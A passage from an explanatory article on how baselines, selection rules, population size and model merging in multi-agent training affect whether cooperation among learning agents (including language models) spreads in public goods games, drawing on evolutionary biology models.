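| Only when many others contribute | Everyone contributes or nobody does, depending on the starting share |

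If the advantage of contributing is positive for some numbers of other contributors and negative for others, the average advantage at a given q weights each value by how often random groups contain that number of other contributors.

Comparing cooperators with defectors in the same group would wrongly suggest that contributing never benefits the contributor, because defectors do better in every mixed group even when it does.

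For complex environments, researchers use a related method called a Schelling diagram, which plots the payoffs of a cooperator and a defector against the number of other cooperators. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) describes how Hughes and colleagues made one for Cleanup in 2018. They created defectors by removing some agents' ability to clean, and cooperators by adding a small group reward to the others' training. Alongside four cooperators, a defector earned more than a fifth cooperator would. This shows that an agent earns more by not cleaning when everyone else cleans, but not whether it earns more by cleaning when nobody else does, which is what distinguishes a volunteer's dilemma from Hamilton's case.

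Team tasks with a pass/fail reward are a common example in language model training. Suppose every member receives b if the team's answer is correct, and an agent that works on the problem loses c, perhaps through a penalty on the length of its output. The game is a volunteer's dilemma if any one member can solve the problem, and a threshold game if the answer needs work from several members.

Unreliable agents have more reason to contribute, because another member's attempt may fail. If each attempt by one of four agents succeeds half the time, the average advantage of trying is 0.5b(1 − 0.5q)³ − c. At c/b = 0.2, the equilibrium share of agents that try is about 53%, up from 42% when every attempt succeeds.

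Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, built a version of the test into training. One model, the Thinker, wrote out reasoning for a mathematics problem, and another, the Solver, gave the final answer. They had the Solver answer alone as well, and credited the Thinker only with the difference between the two results. If the Solver succeeded alone, the Thinker received no credit, whereas an ordinary shared reward would have reinforced whatever the Thinker wrote. In their main comparison, the method beat the shared reward by 1 to 2.2 percentage points on one benchmark for all four models. But with a different training algorithm and another model, it scored 2.6 points below the shared reward on the same benchmark. Results on other benchmarks were mixed, and the method needed extra computation.

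They also show mathematically that subtracting the Solver's solo result leaves the Thinker's expected update unchanged, though it may or may not make the updates less noisy. A shared reward therefore already gives each agent the right incentive on average. That incentive is zero for a superfluous agent, so even a small penalty for effort favours doing nothing. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes such "lazy agents", which contribute little and rely on their teammates, as a persistent problem in multi-agent training.

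## Who is compared with whom

Changing one agent's contribution while holding the others fixed shows whether contributing raises that agent's payoff, but whether contributing spreads also depends on whose payoffs the selection process compares. In the five-player whole-group example with r = 6 and c = 1, contributors net 2.6 and the defectors in their group net 3.6, while defectors in a group without contributors net 0. A contributor therefore earns less than the defectors in its own group but may still do well compared with the whole population.

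### The group or the whole population

Hamilton's model uses a global comparison, in which each individual leaves offspring in proportion to its own payoff, whichever group it belongs to. The comparison would be local if every group sent the same number of offspring to the common pool, however much its members had earned. Individuals would then compete only within their own group, and the between-group part of Price's formula would disappear. Defectors earn more than cooperators in every mixed group, so cooperators would decline in both games, even in the whole-group game when r is far above n.

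A training system can compare agents locally, for example by overwriting the lowest scorer of each episode with a copy of the highest scorer. The DeepMind system of Wang and colleagues compared agents by running averages of the scores they had earned with many different partners, which is much closer to a global comparison.

### How population size matters

Small populations fall between these two cases, because an agent cannot meet itself. If K of N agents cooperate, a cooperator has K − 1 cooperators among its N − 1 possible companions and a defector has K. In the others-only game, a cooperator therefore receives rc(K − 1)/(N − 1) from its companions on average, and a defector receives rcK/(N − 1). The cooperator also pays c, so its average payoff minus the defector's is

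−c − rc/(N − 1).

The number of cooperators and the group size no longer affect the comparison. The benefit r now puts cooperators at a disadvantage, because each one helps everyone in the pool except itself.

*Genetic hitchhiking can promote the initial spread of strong altruism* (Santos and Szathmáry, 2008) expresses the same effect as a relatedness of −1/(N − 1) between companions. Under Hamilton's rule, negative relatedness rules out altruism no matter how large the benefit.

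They also simulated Hamilton's model with 240 individuals in groups of four, with c = 0.1 and r = 2. They introduced a gene for altruism at a frequency of 5% more than 250,000 times, and it disappeared every time, typically within about 16 generations.

The altruism gene sometimes took over when it sat among dozens of other genes that made genetically diverse groups more productive, and when reproduction seldom separated neighbouring genes. Relatedness for the altruism gene was still −1/(N − 1), but it spread along with the successful genes near it. Selection compares whole individuals, so a trait that harms its bearer can survive if it is inherited with useful ones. Copying a neural network also transfers all its traits together, so a cooperative agent that happened to be unusually skilled could spread in the same way. A skilled defector could too, so this effect doesn't favour cooperation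 in general.

In the whole-group game, the contributor's own return partly or fully offsets its cost. Its average payoff minus a defector's is

−c + (rc/n) · (N − n)/(N − 1).

The table gives both differences for groups of five with c = 1.

| Agents in the pool | Others-only game, r = 3 | Whole-group game, r = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1.75 | −1.00 |
| 10 | −1.33 | −0.33 |
| 25 | −1.13 | 0 |
| 50 | −1.06 | +0.10 |
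| Very many | −1.00 | +0.20 |

With five agents, the population is a single group, so local and global comparison are the same, and contributors earn less than non-contributors at any r. In larger pools, contributors earn more if r exceeds n(N − 1)/(N − n). At r = 6 this requires more than 25 agents. In a pool of 50 the threshold is about 5.4, compared with 5 in Hamilton's infinite population. Weak altruism is therefore harder to sustain in a small pool, even though contributing at r = 6 still raises the contributor's own payoff by 0.2.

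Harming others becomes more attractive for the same reason that helping them becomes less attractive. Price and Hamilton called this spite. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, argue that indiscriminate harm in a small population is selfish, because the actor benefits from weaker competitors. In their models, harm is spiteful only if the actor aims it at individuals less related to it than others are. They expect extreme selfishness in small populations and wherever competition is local.

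### Baselines in training

Policy gradient methods also make comparisons, although no agent replaces another. They usually subtract a baseline, an estimate of the normal reward, from the reward an agent received to get the advantage. Actions become more probable if their advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the agent's action leaves the average update unchanged and can make updates less noisy.

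A baseline built from co-players' scores in the same episode does not meet this condition, because an agent's contribution raises those scores. Suppose a designer subtracts the episode's average score from each agent's score. In a whole-group game with i contributors, the resulting advantage is −c(n − i)/n for a contributor and +ic/n for a defector, neither of which depends on the benefit r. With r = 6 and three contributors out of five, the average score is 3, so contributors get −0.4 and defectors +0.6. If one contributor had defected instead, its payoff would have fallen from 2.6 to 2.4, but its advantage would have risen from −0.4 to +0.4, so training would teach it to defect.

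Each agent earns 5 points if all five contribute and nothing if none do. Its advantage is zero in both cases, so the learning signal is the same for the group's best outcome as for its worst.

A baseline taken from other episodes avoids this problem. Contributing then changes the agent's score by −c + rc/n but doesn't change the baseline, so training reinforces weak altruism. Strong altruism still lowers the agent's own score, and no neutral baseline changes that.

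Many systems average scores from several episodes, including the one in question. A contribution raises its group's total by (r − 1)c, and therefore raises an average over N scores by (r − 1)c/N. The net effect on the contributor's advantage is

−c + rc/n − (r − 1)c/N,

which is positive when r exceeds n(N − 1)/(N − n). This is exactly the threshold for a pool of N agents. With r = 6, averaging over five episodes of five players gives 25 scores, and the incentive to contribute disappears just as it does in a breeding population of 25. With 1,000 scores, the threshold is about 5.02, so the distortion hardly matters.

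### What multi-agent methods compare

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, compares several of the model's answers to the same task. The "group" in its name is this set of answers, not a group of players. GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The division changes the scale of the advantages but not their signs.

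In games, the closest equivalent is to play the same situation several times. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) compares several continuations of the same or a comparable game situation. *Dr. MAS* (2026) describes the equivalent for teams. The team attempts one task several times, each attempt receives a single final score, and every agent gets the advantage calculated for its attempt.

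Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, ran several complete games from each random seed, so that chance events in the environment were the same across those games. Each player's baseline was its own average return in the other games and did not include co-players' scores. Even so, language models that began with cooperative tendencies learned to play greedily in all three two-player dilemmas tested, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Using a baseline from other games removes the extra penalty for helping a co-player, but it does not give players a reason to help.

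An agent can also compare its own possible actions. In *GRPO-GCC*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) placed agents on a 200 by 200 grid, where each played whole-group games in five overlapping groups of five. At every update, an agent sampled eight candidate actions and compared the payoffs they would bring. A contributor gets back r/5 of each contribution it makes, whatever its neighbours do, so contributing should become worthwhile at r = 5. The paper reports no cooperation below r = 5, about 60% at r = 5 and full cooperation above it.

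The table of confidence intervals shows cooperation rising more gradually, from 0–36% at r = 4.5 to 85–99% at r = 5.5, but the rise is centred near the predicted value. On the same grid, agents that imitated others according to payoff began to cooperate at about r = 3.6. Fixed neighbours let cooperators form clusters, which helps cooperation when agents imitate others but makes no difference to an agent that weighs only its own actions.

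Some methods do mix co-players' scores into the baseline. *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (2026) normalises over all the experience in a training batch. It does this because each agent in a chain receives input that depends on what earlier agents wrote, so two attempts at the same problem soon stop being comparable. Co-players' scores are part of the batch average, but they have little weight if the batch is large.

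In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) started from a simple extension of GRPO that pooled every player's results from a game. They rejected it because players in different roles can expect different returns (going first in tic-tac-toe is an advantage, for example), and instead calculated a separate average for each role. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) describes a related method that estimates the expected return for each role separately. If each role has one player per episode, either method also keeps co-players' returns out of an agent's baseline, which removes the penalty for helping them. Yuan and colleagues trained on tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and the cooperative card game Hanabi, so their results don't show whether this matters in a public goods game.

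Pooling roles can erase the learning signal. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) analyses zero-sum games in which one output contains the strategies for both players. If that output scores +3 in one role, it scores −3 in the other, so putting both scores into one comparison set makes the two updates cancel exactly. The proof applies only to this arrangement, and using separate copies of the policy or separate comparison sets avoids the problem. The same cancellation would occur in a public goods game if one output decided for every member and the baseline were the episode's average, because the members' advantages would sum to zero.

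None of these methods compares agents only with their co-players in a social dilemma, so the prediction that such a baseline would suppress weak altruism rests on algebra. However, a detailed study with language models has examined how local comparison affects selection.

### Selecting language models in one group or many

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested one model from each of five providers: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Six players each start with 40 units and contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. After every round, everyone sees what each player contributed. If the pool reaches 120, all players keep what they have left. Otherwise, all six lose their savings with a known probability, called the risk. An equal split of the target is 20 units each, or 2 per round.

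The study included 3,950 games. In some, copies of one model played together at eleven levels of risk. In others, a single model played with five scripted partners. Every pair of models also played together in groups mixed in every possible ratio. The remaining games tested changes to the prompt and other settings.

When copies of the same model played together, four of the five models contributed about the equal share at every risk level above zero. Four also contributed at zero risk, when doing so cost them money and helped nobody. Telling the models that only their own cash mattered almost eliminated these zero-risk contributions in Claude and Gemini, but Grok still gave away nearly everything. With scripted partners, models made the most profitable choices in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all 186 the most profitable choice was the equal share.

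The contribution patterns of Gemini and Qwen are especially important for selection. Gemini almost always contributed exactly 2 per round, and its groups always reached the target. Qwen usually contributed 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, so its groups reached the target in only 2% of games.

Huynh and colleagues then used the measured payoffs to calculate which model would spread through a population. Each agent plays with five others drawn at random, and its success is its average payoff over the groups it could join. Agents copy one another by a rule called Fermi imitation, which makes a lower earner more likely to copy a higher earner than the reverse. At the study's standard setting, an agent has a 73% chance of copying another that earns 1 unit more. New models enter rarely, one at a time, and either take over or disappear before the next arrives. The calculation,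 in which the models themselves do not learn, gives the share of time that each would dominate in the long run.

The table gives the leading model with its share of that time, and how often groups would reach the target.

| Risk | Population of 6 | Target met | Population of 30 | Target met | Target met if models are picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Qwen, 89% | 9% | Qwen, 100% | 0% | 76% |
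| 0.5 | Qwen, 66% | 28% | Gemini, 100% | 100% | 75% |
| 0.9 | Qwen, 47% | 47% | Gemini, 100% | 100% | 76% |

In a population of six, everyone is in the same group and faces the same pool and the same lottery. Members differ only in what they contributed, so selection favours whoever contributed least. At a risk of 0.9, selection in one group lowers the success rate to 47%, compared with the 76% that a random choice of model would achieve. With stronger selection, where imitation responds ten times as strongly to payoffs, the rate falls to 1%.

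The payoffs explain why a slightly larger population behaves so differently. At a risk of 0.9, six Gemini agents earn 20 each. If a Qwen agent replaces one of them, the group often misses the target, and the expected payoff falls to 9.5 for the Qwen agent and 9.2 for each Gemini agent. The Qwen agent therefore earns over 10 units less than an agent in an all-Gemini group, but more than every agent it can be compared with.

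In a population of seven, each Gemini agent avoids the Qwen agent in one game out of six and earns 20 there. That raises its average to 11.0, above Qwen's 9.5. In a population of 30, Gemini's average is 18.1. The overall winner depends on every intermediate mixture of models, but it switches to Gemini at seven agents when the risk is 0.9 and at eight when it is 0.5.

In this threshold game, a contribution that secures the target also protects the contributor's own savings, so Gemini's success is not a case of strong altruism surviving random grouping. At a risk of 0.9, a player who pays the final 2 units needed keeps 20 for certain, while one who withholds them has a one-in-ten chance of keeping 22. Over the whole game, a player who pays an equal share when the other five do too keeps 20 units, compared with an expected 4 for paying nothing. At a risk of 0.1, paying nothing leaves an expected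 36 units, so reaching the target is not worthwhile for the individual or the group.

Huynh and colleagues found the same winners in at least 93% of the samples they drew to test for statistical noise. The results depended more on the strength of selection and on which models were included. With selection a tenth as strong, no model dominated the population of six more than 34% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Luna narrowly led there at moderate and high risk, although Gemini still led in the population of 30. GPT-5.6 Luna also won in the population of six at all three risk levels when Qwen was removed, and in the population of 30 at moderate and high risk when Gemini was removed.

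The prompt's wording also matters, because the selection results use only the original version. When the researchers deleted two phrases hinting at an equal split, Qwen's average contribution at low and high risk rose from about 18 units to 35. It then reached the target but contributed more than necessary, and selection might no longer have favoured it. Population size also affects how easily a newcomer can take over by chance, so the difference between 6 and 30 agents does not isolate the effect of comparison.

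## How successful behaviour is copied

After comparing its agents, a system has to make new ones from the more successful. In Hamilton's model, each offspring has one parent and inherits that parent's type. Fontanari and Santos changed only this part of the model, giving every offspring two different parents from the same group, and found that strong altruism can then spread without assortment or punishment. Their result shows that the details of inheritance matter here, although biologists who study behaviour often assume they don't, a simplification that Alan Grafen named the "phenotypic gambit".

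### Why pairs favour cooperators

Each offspring must have two different parents, so in a group of two, both members are parents of every offspring. Each offspring is equally likely to take its type from either parent. A cooperator paired with a defector therefore passes its type to half of their offspring on average, even though the defector earned more.

With c = 0.1 and r = 5, the cooperator in a mixed pair has a payoff of 0.9 and the defector 1.5. In Hamilton's single-parent version, cooperators would make up 0.9/2.4 of the pair's offspring, or 37.5%. With two parents they make up 50%, so within-group selection has disappeared. Between-group selection has not, since two cooperators leave 2.8 offspring on average, a mixed pair 2.4 and two defectors 2. The change in one generation is

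Δq = +c(r − 1)q(1 − q)/[2(1 + cq(r − 1))],

which is positive for any r above 1. From a starting share of 0.5, cooperators rise to about 0.542 in one generation, whereas in Hamilton's model they fall to 0.479.

This works only if the parents are different individuals. Fontanari and Santos also analysed a version in which one individual can be both parents, and its results are identical to Hamilton's.

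### Larger groups

In groups of three or more, members compete again to become parents. The model draws the first parent with probability proportional to payoff, removes it, and draws the second from the remaining members in the same way.

Removing the first parent before choosing the second helps cooperators. In a group of one cooperator and three defectors, the first parent is usually a defector, so the cooperator then competes with two defectors instead of three to be the second parent. In a group of one defector and three cooperators, the defector can be only one of the two parents, so it passes its type to at most half of the group's offspring, however much it earns.

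The effect is small in the earlier example of groups of four with c = 0.1 and r = 5.

| Cooperators among the four members | Cooperators among the offspring, one parent | Cooperators among the offspring, two parents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.5% | 21.3% |
| 2 | 44.4% | 45.7% |
| 3 | 71.2% | 72.1% |

Cooperators now fall from 0.5 of the population to 0.488 in one generation, about half as fast as in Hamilton's model. But a larger benefit can reverse the decline, which was impossible with one parent.

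For example, when c = 0.1, a lone cooperator among three defectors becomes the first parent 0.9 times per generation on average, just as often as it would be the only parent in Hamilton's model. It becomes the second parent more often, approaching 1.35 times as r grows. Since it passes on its type only half the time, it leaves at most (0.9 + 1.35)/2, or 1.125, cooperative offspring. At r = 5 it leaves 0.94, so cooperators die out. At r = 29.4 it leaves exactly one, and rare cooperators spread when r is higher.

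For groups of any size above two, Fontanari and Santos show that rare cooperators can invade only if

c < 1/(2n − 3) and r > (n − 1)(2n − 3 − c)/[1 − (2n − 3)c].

The cost has an upper limit because the lone cooperator's number of offspring levels off as r grows. In groups of four, the limit is 0.2, relative to a baseline payoff of 1. At that cost, the cooperator would have at most one cooperative offspring, however large the benefit.

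This solves the problem of origination, but only if the benefits are large. At c = 0.1 and r = 29.4, an individual that gives up a tenth of its baseline payoff roughly doubles the payoff of each of its three companions. Fontanari and Santos acknowledge that the required benefits are high, and suggest looking for them among viruses that infect the same cell and recombine there, and among early self-copying molecules, whose enzymes could speed up reactions by many orders of magnitude. The model of enzyme production they cite makes a very large r plausible, but it uses the whole-group game, so it does not show that the producers were strong altruists.

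### Starting shares and chance

Cooperators that cannot invade when rare may still take over if they start as a larger share of the population. In groups of four with c = 0.05, they die out at r = 5 and take over at r = 25, whatever their starting share. At r = 15, they take over only if they start as more than about 55% of the population. The model has no stable mixture of cooperators and defectors at any setting.

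Fontanari and Santos focus on the harshest case, c = 1, in which a cooperator gives up its entire baseline payoff. A cooperator grouped only with defectors then leaves no offspring, so cooperators depend on meeting each other by chance. For large r, the starting share they need is about (4n − 6)/r. In groups of four, this is 10% at r = 100 and 1% at r = 1,000. Defectors win from any mixed start if r is below about 10.3 in groups of four, or about 78 in groups of eight.

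These formulas assume infinitely many groups, so Fontanari and Santos also simulated finite populations. With 10,000 groups, individual runs followed the calculated curves closely. For smaller populations, they set c = 1 and made each individual a cooperator with probability 1/2. According to the formulas, cooperators that start as half the population win in groups of four if r exceeds 20.4. In simulations with 400 to 3,200 groups and 10,000 runs at each setting, cooperators usually won when r was well above this value and lost when it was well below. Near it, either type could win by chance.

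The range of r in which chance decided the outcome was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of groups. This range was wider for larger groups, which also needed a larger benefit. The dividing line in r rose from 9.6 in groups of three to 51.8 in groups of six. The smallest population in the comparison across group sizes had 1,200 individuals. A training pool of 50 agents forms only about 12 groups of four, so chance would matter over a much wider range of r.

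In another set of simulations, each individual was male or female, and a group without both sexes left no offspring. Cooperators took over at lower values of r than before. Individuals competed to become parents only with others of their own sex, so each had fewer rivals inside its group.

### How much two parents weaken competition

Fontanari and Santos do not express their result in terms of λ, the strength of within-group selection relative to Hamilton's model, but λ can be derived from their rule for choosing parents. Suppose selection is weak, so that all payoffs are close to 1, and let d be the small amount by which a member's payoff exceeds its group's average. Its chance of becoming the first parent is (1 + d)/n, as in Hamilton's model. Its chance of becoming the second parent is

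[1 + d(n² − 3n + 1)/(n − 1)²]/n.

A high earner gains less in the second draw because it is likelier to have taken the first place already. In groups of four, its advantage in the second draw is 5/9 of its advantage in the first. In pairs the factor is −1, because the second parent is simply whichever member was not the first. The two parents have equal influence on the offspring's type, so λ is the average of 1 and this factor:

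λ = 1 − n/[2(n − 1)²].

For n = 4, λ is 7/9, or about 0.78. Substituting λ into the earlier condition, r > (1 + λ(n − 1))/(1 − λ), gives r > (n − 1)(2n − 3), so r must exceed 15 in groups of four. The published condition for invasion reduces to the same expression when c is very small.

| Group size | λ | r must exceed, if c is very small | Rare cooperators need c below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
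| 3 | 0.63 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 15 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 28 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 91 | 0.08 |

The λ calculation assumes weak selection from the start, so the limit on the cost does not appear in it. The advantage of two parents fades quickly as groups grow, as both columns on the right show. In the game with five players and tripled contributions, the benefit would have to be more than nine times larger for cooperation to spread this way.

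The derivation also shows that the parents don't need to be mixed. A training system could select two different members of a group by score, toss a coin to choose between them, and copy the chosen one in full. This would reproduce the model exactly, because the second parent matters only through its chance of being the one the offspring takes after.

### Copying one network

In standard population-based training, an agent copies one other agent at a time. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) introduced the method and tested several copying rules. Under one rule, an agent in the bottom 20% of the population copied the weights and settings of a random agent in the top 20%. Under another, an agent compared its last ten episode rewards with those of a random member of the population, and copied that agent if its average was higher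 by a statistically significant margin.

Every copy therefore has a single source, which the system chooses from the whole population. The rules differ from Hamilton's because whether an agent is copied depends on its rank or a clear difference in reward, not on the exact size of its payoff. If cooperating lowers an agent's payoff too little to change its rank, the loss might have no effect for a while. It still gives cooperators no advantage, and a loss large enough to affect the ranking works against them.

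### Merging two networks

Developers can also combine the weights of two trained networks into one, which is called model merging. The networks usually need the same architecture, and merging works best if they started from the same trained model. Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025), in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, built an evolutionary version at Sakana AI. Their algorithm keeps an archive of models (15 in the experiment with language models). It picks one parent for its overall score and a second for doing well where the first does badly. It then cuts both lists of weights at a random point and blends the parts before and after the cut in opposite proportions. The merged model enters the archive if it outperforms the worst model there.

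*Knowledge Fusion By Evolving Weights of Language Models* (2024) creates each new model by combining existing ones. It then compares the new model with its parent on a set of test tasks and keeps the better of the two in the population.

Both methods resemble sexual reproduction more closely than plain copying does, but neither is likely to help strong altruists, because both choose parents from the whole archive. Fontanari and Santos's result depends on drawing both parents from the group that played together, which weakens competition within the group without reducing the differences between groups. Drawing two different parents from a whole pool of 50 agents weakens all selection equally, by about 1% if selection is weak, so cooperators would still decline.

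Inheritance also differs from the biological model, where an offspring of a cooperator and a defector is entirely one or the other. A merged network may instead contribute some of the time. In an early demonstration of such blending, *Rewarded soups* (2023) averaged the weights of copies of one model that had been trained on different rewards. Changing each copy's share of the average traded off the abilities that the separate rewards had produced.

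Not every trait ends up halfway between the parents, however. Abrantes and colleagues merged a model that scored 74% on a mathematics test and 0% on a web shopping test with one that scored 6% and 89%. The best merged models averaged 40% on mathematics, almost exactly halfway, but 87% on shopping, nearly as high as the better parent. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026), models that mixed a network's original weights with its fine-tuned ones judged image preferences more accurately than a straight line between the two networks' accuracies would predict, though the unmixed fine-tuned network was still the best. A merged agent's willingness to cooperate would therefore have to be measured, because its parents' behaviour does not reliably predict it.

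Blending would also weaken selection over time. Suppose that merging two agents gives a child whose probability of contributing is the average of theirs. The average across the pool would change just as it would if each child inherited one parent's probability. But with random pairing, the variance among agents would halve every round, leaving about 3% after five rounds. Between-group and within-group selection are both proportional to this variance, so both would fade. The pool would settle close to whatever level of cooperation it had reached, unless learning or random changes created new differences.

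Abrantes and colleagues found a similar loss of variety when they evolved networks to recognize handwritten digits, a task that is not a social dilemma. They used an ordinary genetic algorithm with and without merging. Merging led to faster progress early on, but the population then lost its diversity and settled on a worse solution. Selection also removes diversity, so the experiment does not measure the effect of blending alone. Fontanari and Santos leave open whether their result would hold if altruism were a matter of degree, as it usually is in a neural network.

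No one appears to have published a test of the two-parent prediction with learning agents in a social dilemma, although older research that evolved small networks by recombining them may contain something close. The experiment would not be difficult. Agents would play the others-only game in random groups of four, and each group would supply new agents in proportion to its total score. Each new agent would have one parent in one set of runs and two different parents from the same group in the other. If cooperating lowers an agent's score only very slightly and agents do not learn between rounds of copying, cooperators should spread only in the two-parent runs, and only if r is above 15. A version with merged networks could then show how much blending changes the result. *Mergenetic* (Minut, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) provides an open-source library for evolutionary merging of language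 models that runs on modest hardware.

### Cooperation that spreads with another skill

Suppose a pool of 50 agents plays the others-only game with r = 3 and c = 1, so that defectors average about 1.06 points more than cooperators. If one cooperator has also learned a skill that earns it 2 extra points per episode, it scores about 0.94 points more than unskilled defectors. The system copies this agent because of its skill, and its cooperation spreads too, which geneticists call hitchhiking.

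In Santos and Szathmáry's simulations, the gene for altruism sat in the middle of up to 64 others on a single chromosome, each with three versions. If a group contained two versions of one of these other genes, its members' payoff was about 50% higher, and if it contained all three, about twice as high.

Chromosomes paired at random across the whole population and exchanged segments before the next groups formed. When exchanges between neighbouring genes were very rare, at most one in a thousand per generation, the population often ended up with a few types of chromosome that complemented each other. An altruism gene on one of these could last for a very long time. In one run with eight other genes and no exchanges, three types remained, and the one that carried altruism made up about 28% of the population.

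With 64 other genes and an exchange rate of one in 200, altruism took over completely in about one of every 1,700 introductions. Each introduction started at a frequency of 5%, so a gene with no effect on payoffs would have taken over in about one of every 20. Hitchhiking thus occasionally let altruism take over, but altruism was still a large handicap.

The effect also had clear limits:

- When neighbouring genes separated in a tenth of cases or more, altruism disappeared quickly.
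- In groups of 16 or more, the protection largely vanished, because big random groups all contain much the same variety.
- With only eight other genes, altruism no longer persisted in populations of 500 or more. With at least 32, it often persisted even among 2,000 individuals.

The altruists' success was not permanent either, because a defector with the same favourable set of other genes could still invade the population. It would have the advantages of those genes without the loss of fitness that altruism causes. Santos and Szathmáry therefore present hitchhiking as an explanation of how altruism might begin, and consider its long-term survival a separate problem.

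Hitchhiking is most likely when networks are copied whole, but agents usually keep learning between copies. A copy of the skilled cooperator may keep the skill but stop contributing, which gives it the full advantage of 1.06 points over its relatives. Learning can therefore produce the defector that ends hitchhiking in the biological model, and much sooner than a rare mutation would. Traits can also become more common in reinforcement learning without any copying between agents, and Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure the training pressures responsible.

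Merging can separate skill from cooperation, as the exchange of chromosome segments can, but traits that nobody selected for can still survive it. Abrantes and colleagues merged image generators and selected the results only for how well they followed Japanese captions, yet the final model also followed English captions well. When given the same caption in both languages, it produced two images that were more alike than the pairs produced by any of the models it came from. This is only weak evidence that cooperation would survive merging, because strong altruism lowers a model's score and understanding English did not.

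Jaderberg and colleagues traced the family trees of two populations in population-based training, one learning Atari games and one generating images. In each, all the final agents descended from a single initial agent, which shows how far one agent's traits can spread. They also observed that copying quickly spread discoveries that agents had made by lucky exploration of their environment.

In a social dilemma, a pool of 50 cooperators could all have inherited their behaviour from one skilled or lucky ancestor. They would then count as one observation, and only repeated runs from fresh starting networks could show whether training favours cooperation. Researchers could test directly whether cooperation had hitchhiked on skill by starting a new pool with equal numbers of equally skilled cooperators and defectors. If cooperators had spread only because of their skill, they should decline in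 the new pool.

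## Learning from one's own reward

Copying and merging change a pool by replacing some agents with others. An agent that learns from its own reward stays in the pool without having to outscore anyone.

### The policy gradient with a random partner

Suppose two agents play the others-only game once. Contributing costs c and gives the partner a benefit b = rc. One agent contributes with probability x, and the rest of the pool contributes with probability y on average. If the matchmaker picks the partner at random, the agent's expected reward is

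J = by − cx.

Raising x lowers J at a rate of c. The benefit does not affect this rate because the partner's contribution does not depend on the agent's action. The partner is assigned regardless of the agent's behaviour and acts without seeing the agent's choice. In a group of n, the other members together give the agent rcy on average, whatever the agent's x, so J again falls at a rate of c.

A network usually stores a score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to the exponential of its score. A policy gradient step changes the scores, and this has less effect on x when x is close to 0 or 1. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, worked out how such an agent changes on average under REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient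 algorithm. With one round per episode, their equation becomes

dx/dt = −2αcx²(1 − x)²,

where α is the learning rate and t counts the agent's updates. They proved that under these average dynamics, a large population in which agents switch to a new random partner after every round ends in full defection, whatever the initial spread of probabilities. It also ends in full defection if partners stay together, because the agents in this model remember nothing and cannot respond to each other.

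### How learning differs from selection

Hamilton's recurrence, Δq = −cq(1 − q)/(1 + cq(r − 1)), also multiplies −c by a positive number. The resemblance has a known explanation. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, studied a version of a learning model that R. R. Bush and F. Mosteller had published in the 1950s. In a simple form of it, payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and an agent that earns u from an action moves its probability of repeating that action a fraction αu of the way towards 1. With probability x the agent contributes, which raises x by αu(1 − x). With probability 1 − x it defects, which lowers x by αux. If contributing earns u₁ on average and defecting earns u₂, the average change is

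αx(1 − x)(u₁ − u₂) = −αcx(1 − x).

This is the replicator equation, a standard model of evolution in which a type's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. Börgers and Sarin showed that the learning model converges to the replicator equation as its steps become very small. Hamilton's recurrence is nearly the same when c is small. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives an equation of the same form for actor–critic learning, in which an agent uses estimates of future reward to guide changes in its policy.

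In the learning version, however, x is each agent's probability of contributing, not the share of the population that contributes. If every individual in Hamilton's model contributed exactly half the time, nothing would change, because selection acts only on inherited differences. Identical learners start contributing less at once, because each tries both actions. Some groups still earn more than others by chance, but each learner updates by comparing its own actions, not group totals.

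Pool size also stops mattering, because a learner does not compete with the agents it helps. Its disadvantage stays at c, and in the whole-group game contributing is worthwhile whenever r exceeds n. For the same reason, a learner has no incentive to give up reward just to lower another agent's score.

A larger benefit slows the decline in Hamilton's model. For a learner, it leaves the average update unchanged but makes the cost harder to detect. With b = 3 and c = 0.1, if an agent's partners contribute half the time, their choices make its reward vary with a standard deviation of 1.5. The agent would need about 3,600 games, split evenly between its two actions, to estimate the 0.1 difference in their average rewards to within 0.05. A learner that takes large steps after a few games can therefore move toward the action with the lower average reward for a while.

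### How fast contributing declines

Cooperation declines from any starting level, because the slope is −c for every x and y. Untrained agents often start out contributing about half the time, and starting higher would only delay the decline.

The delay can be long. The table shows how many one-round games an agent needs at α = 0.01 and c = 0.1, calculated from the two equations for average change.

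| Change in the agent's probability of contributing | Replicator equation | Softmax policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| From 50% to 10% | 2,200 | 6,600 |
| From 50% to 1% | 4,600 | 54,000 |
| From 99% to 50% | 4,600 | 54,000 |

A policy gradient agent that starts out contributing 99% of the time would still contribute almost always after several thousand games. Cooperation that remains at the end of a short run may therefore just be declining slowly. Many training algorithms rescale their updates, so actual speeds can differ greatly from those in the table.

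### What exploration leaves behind

Designers often want agents to keep trying different actions. One common method adds a bonus of weight τ for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the agent's choices are. In the one-shot game the agent then maximises

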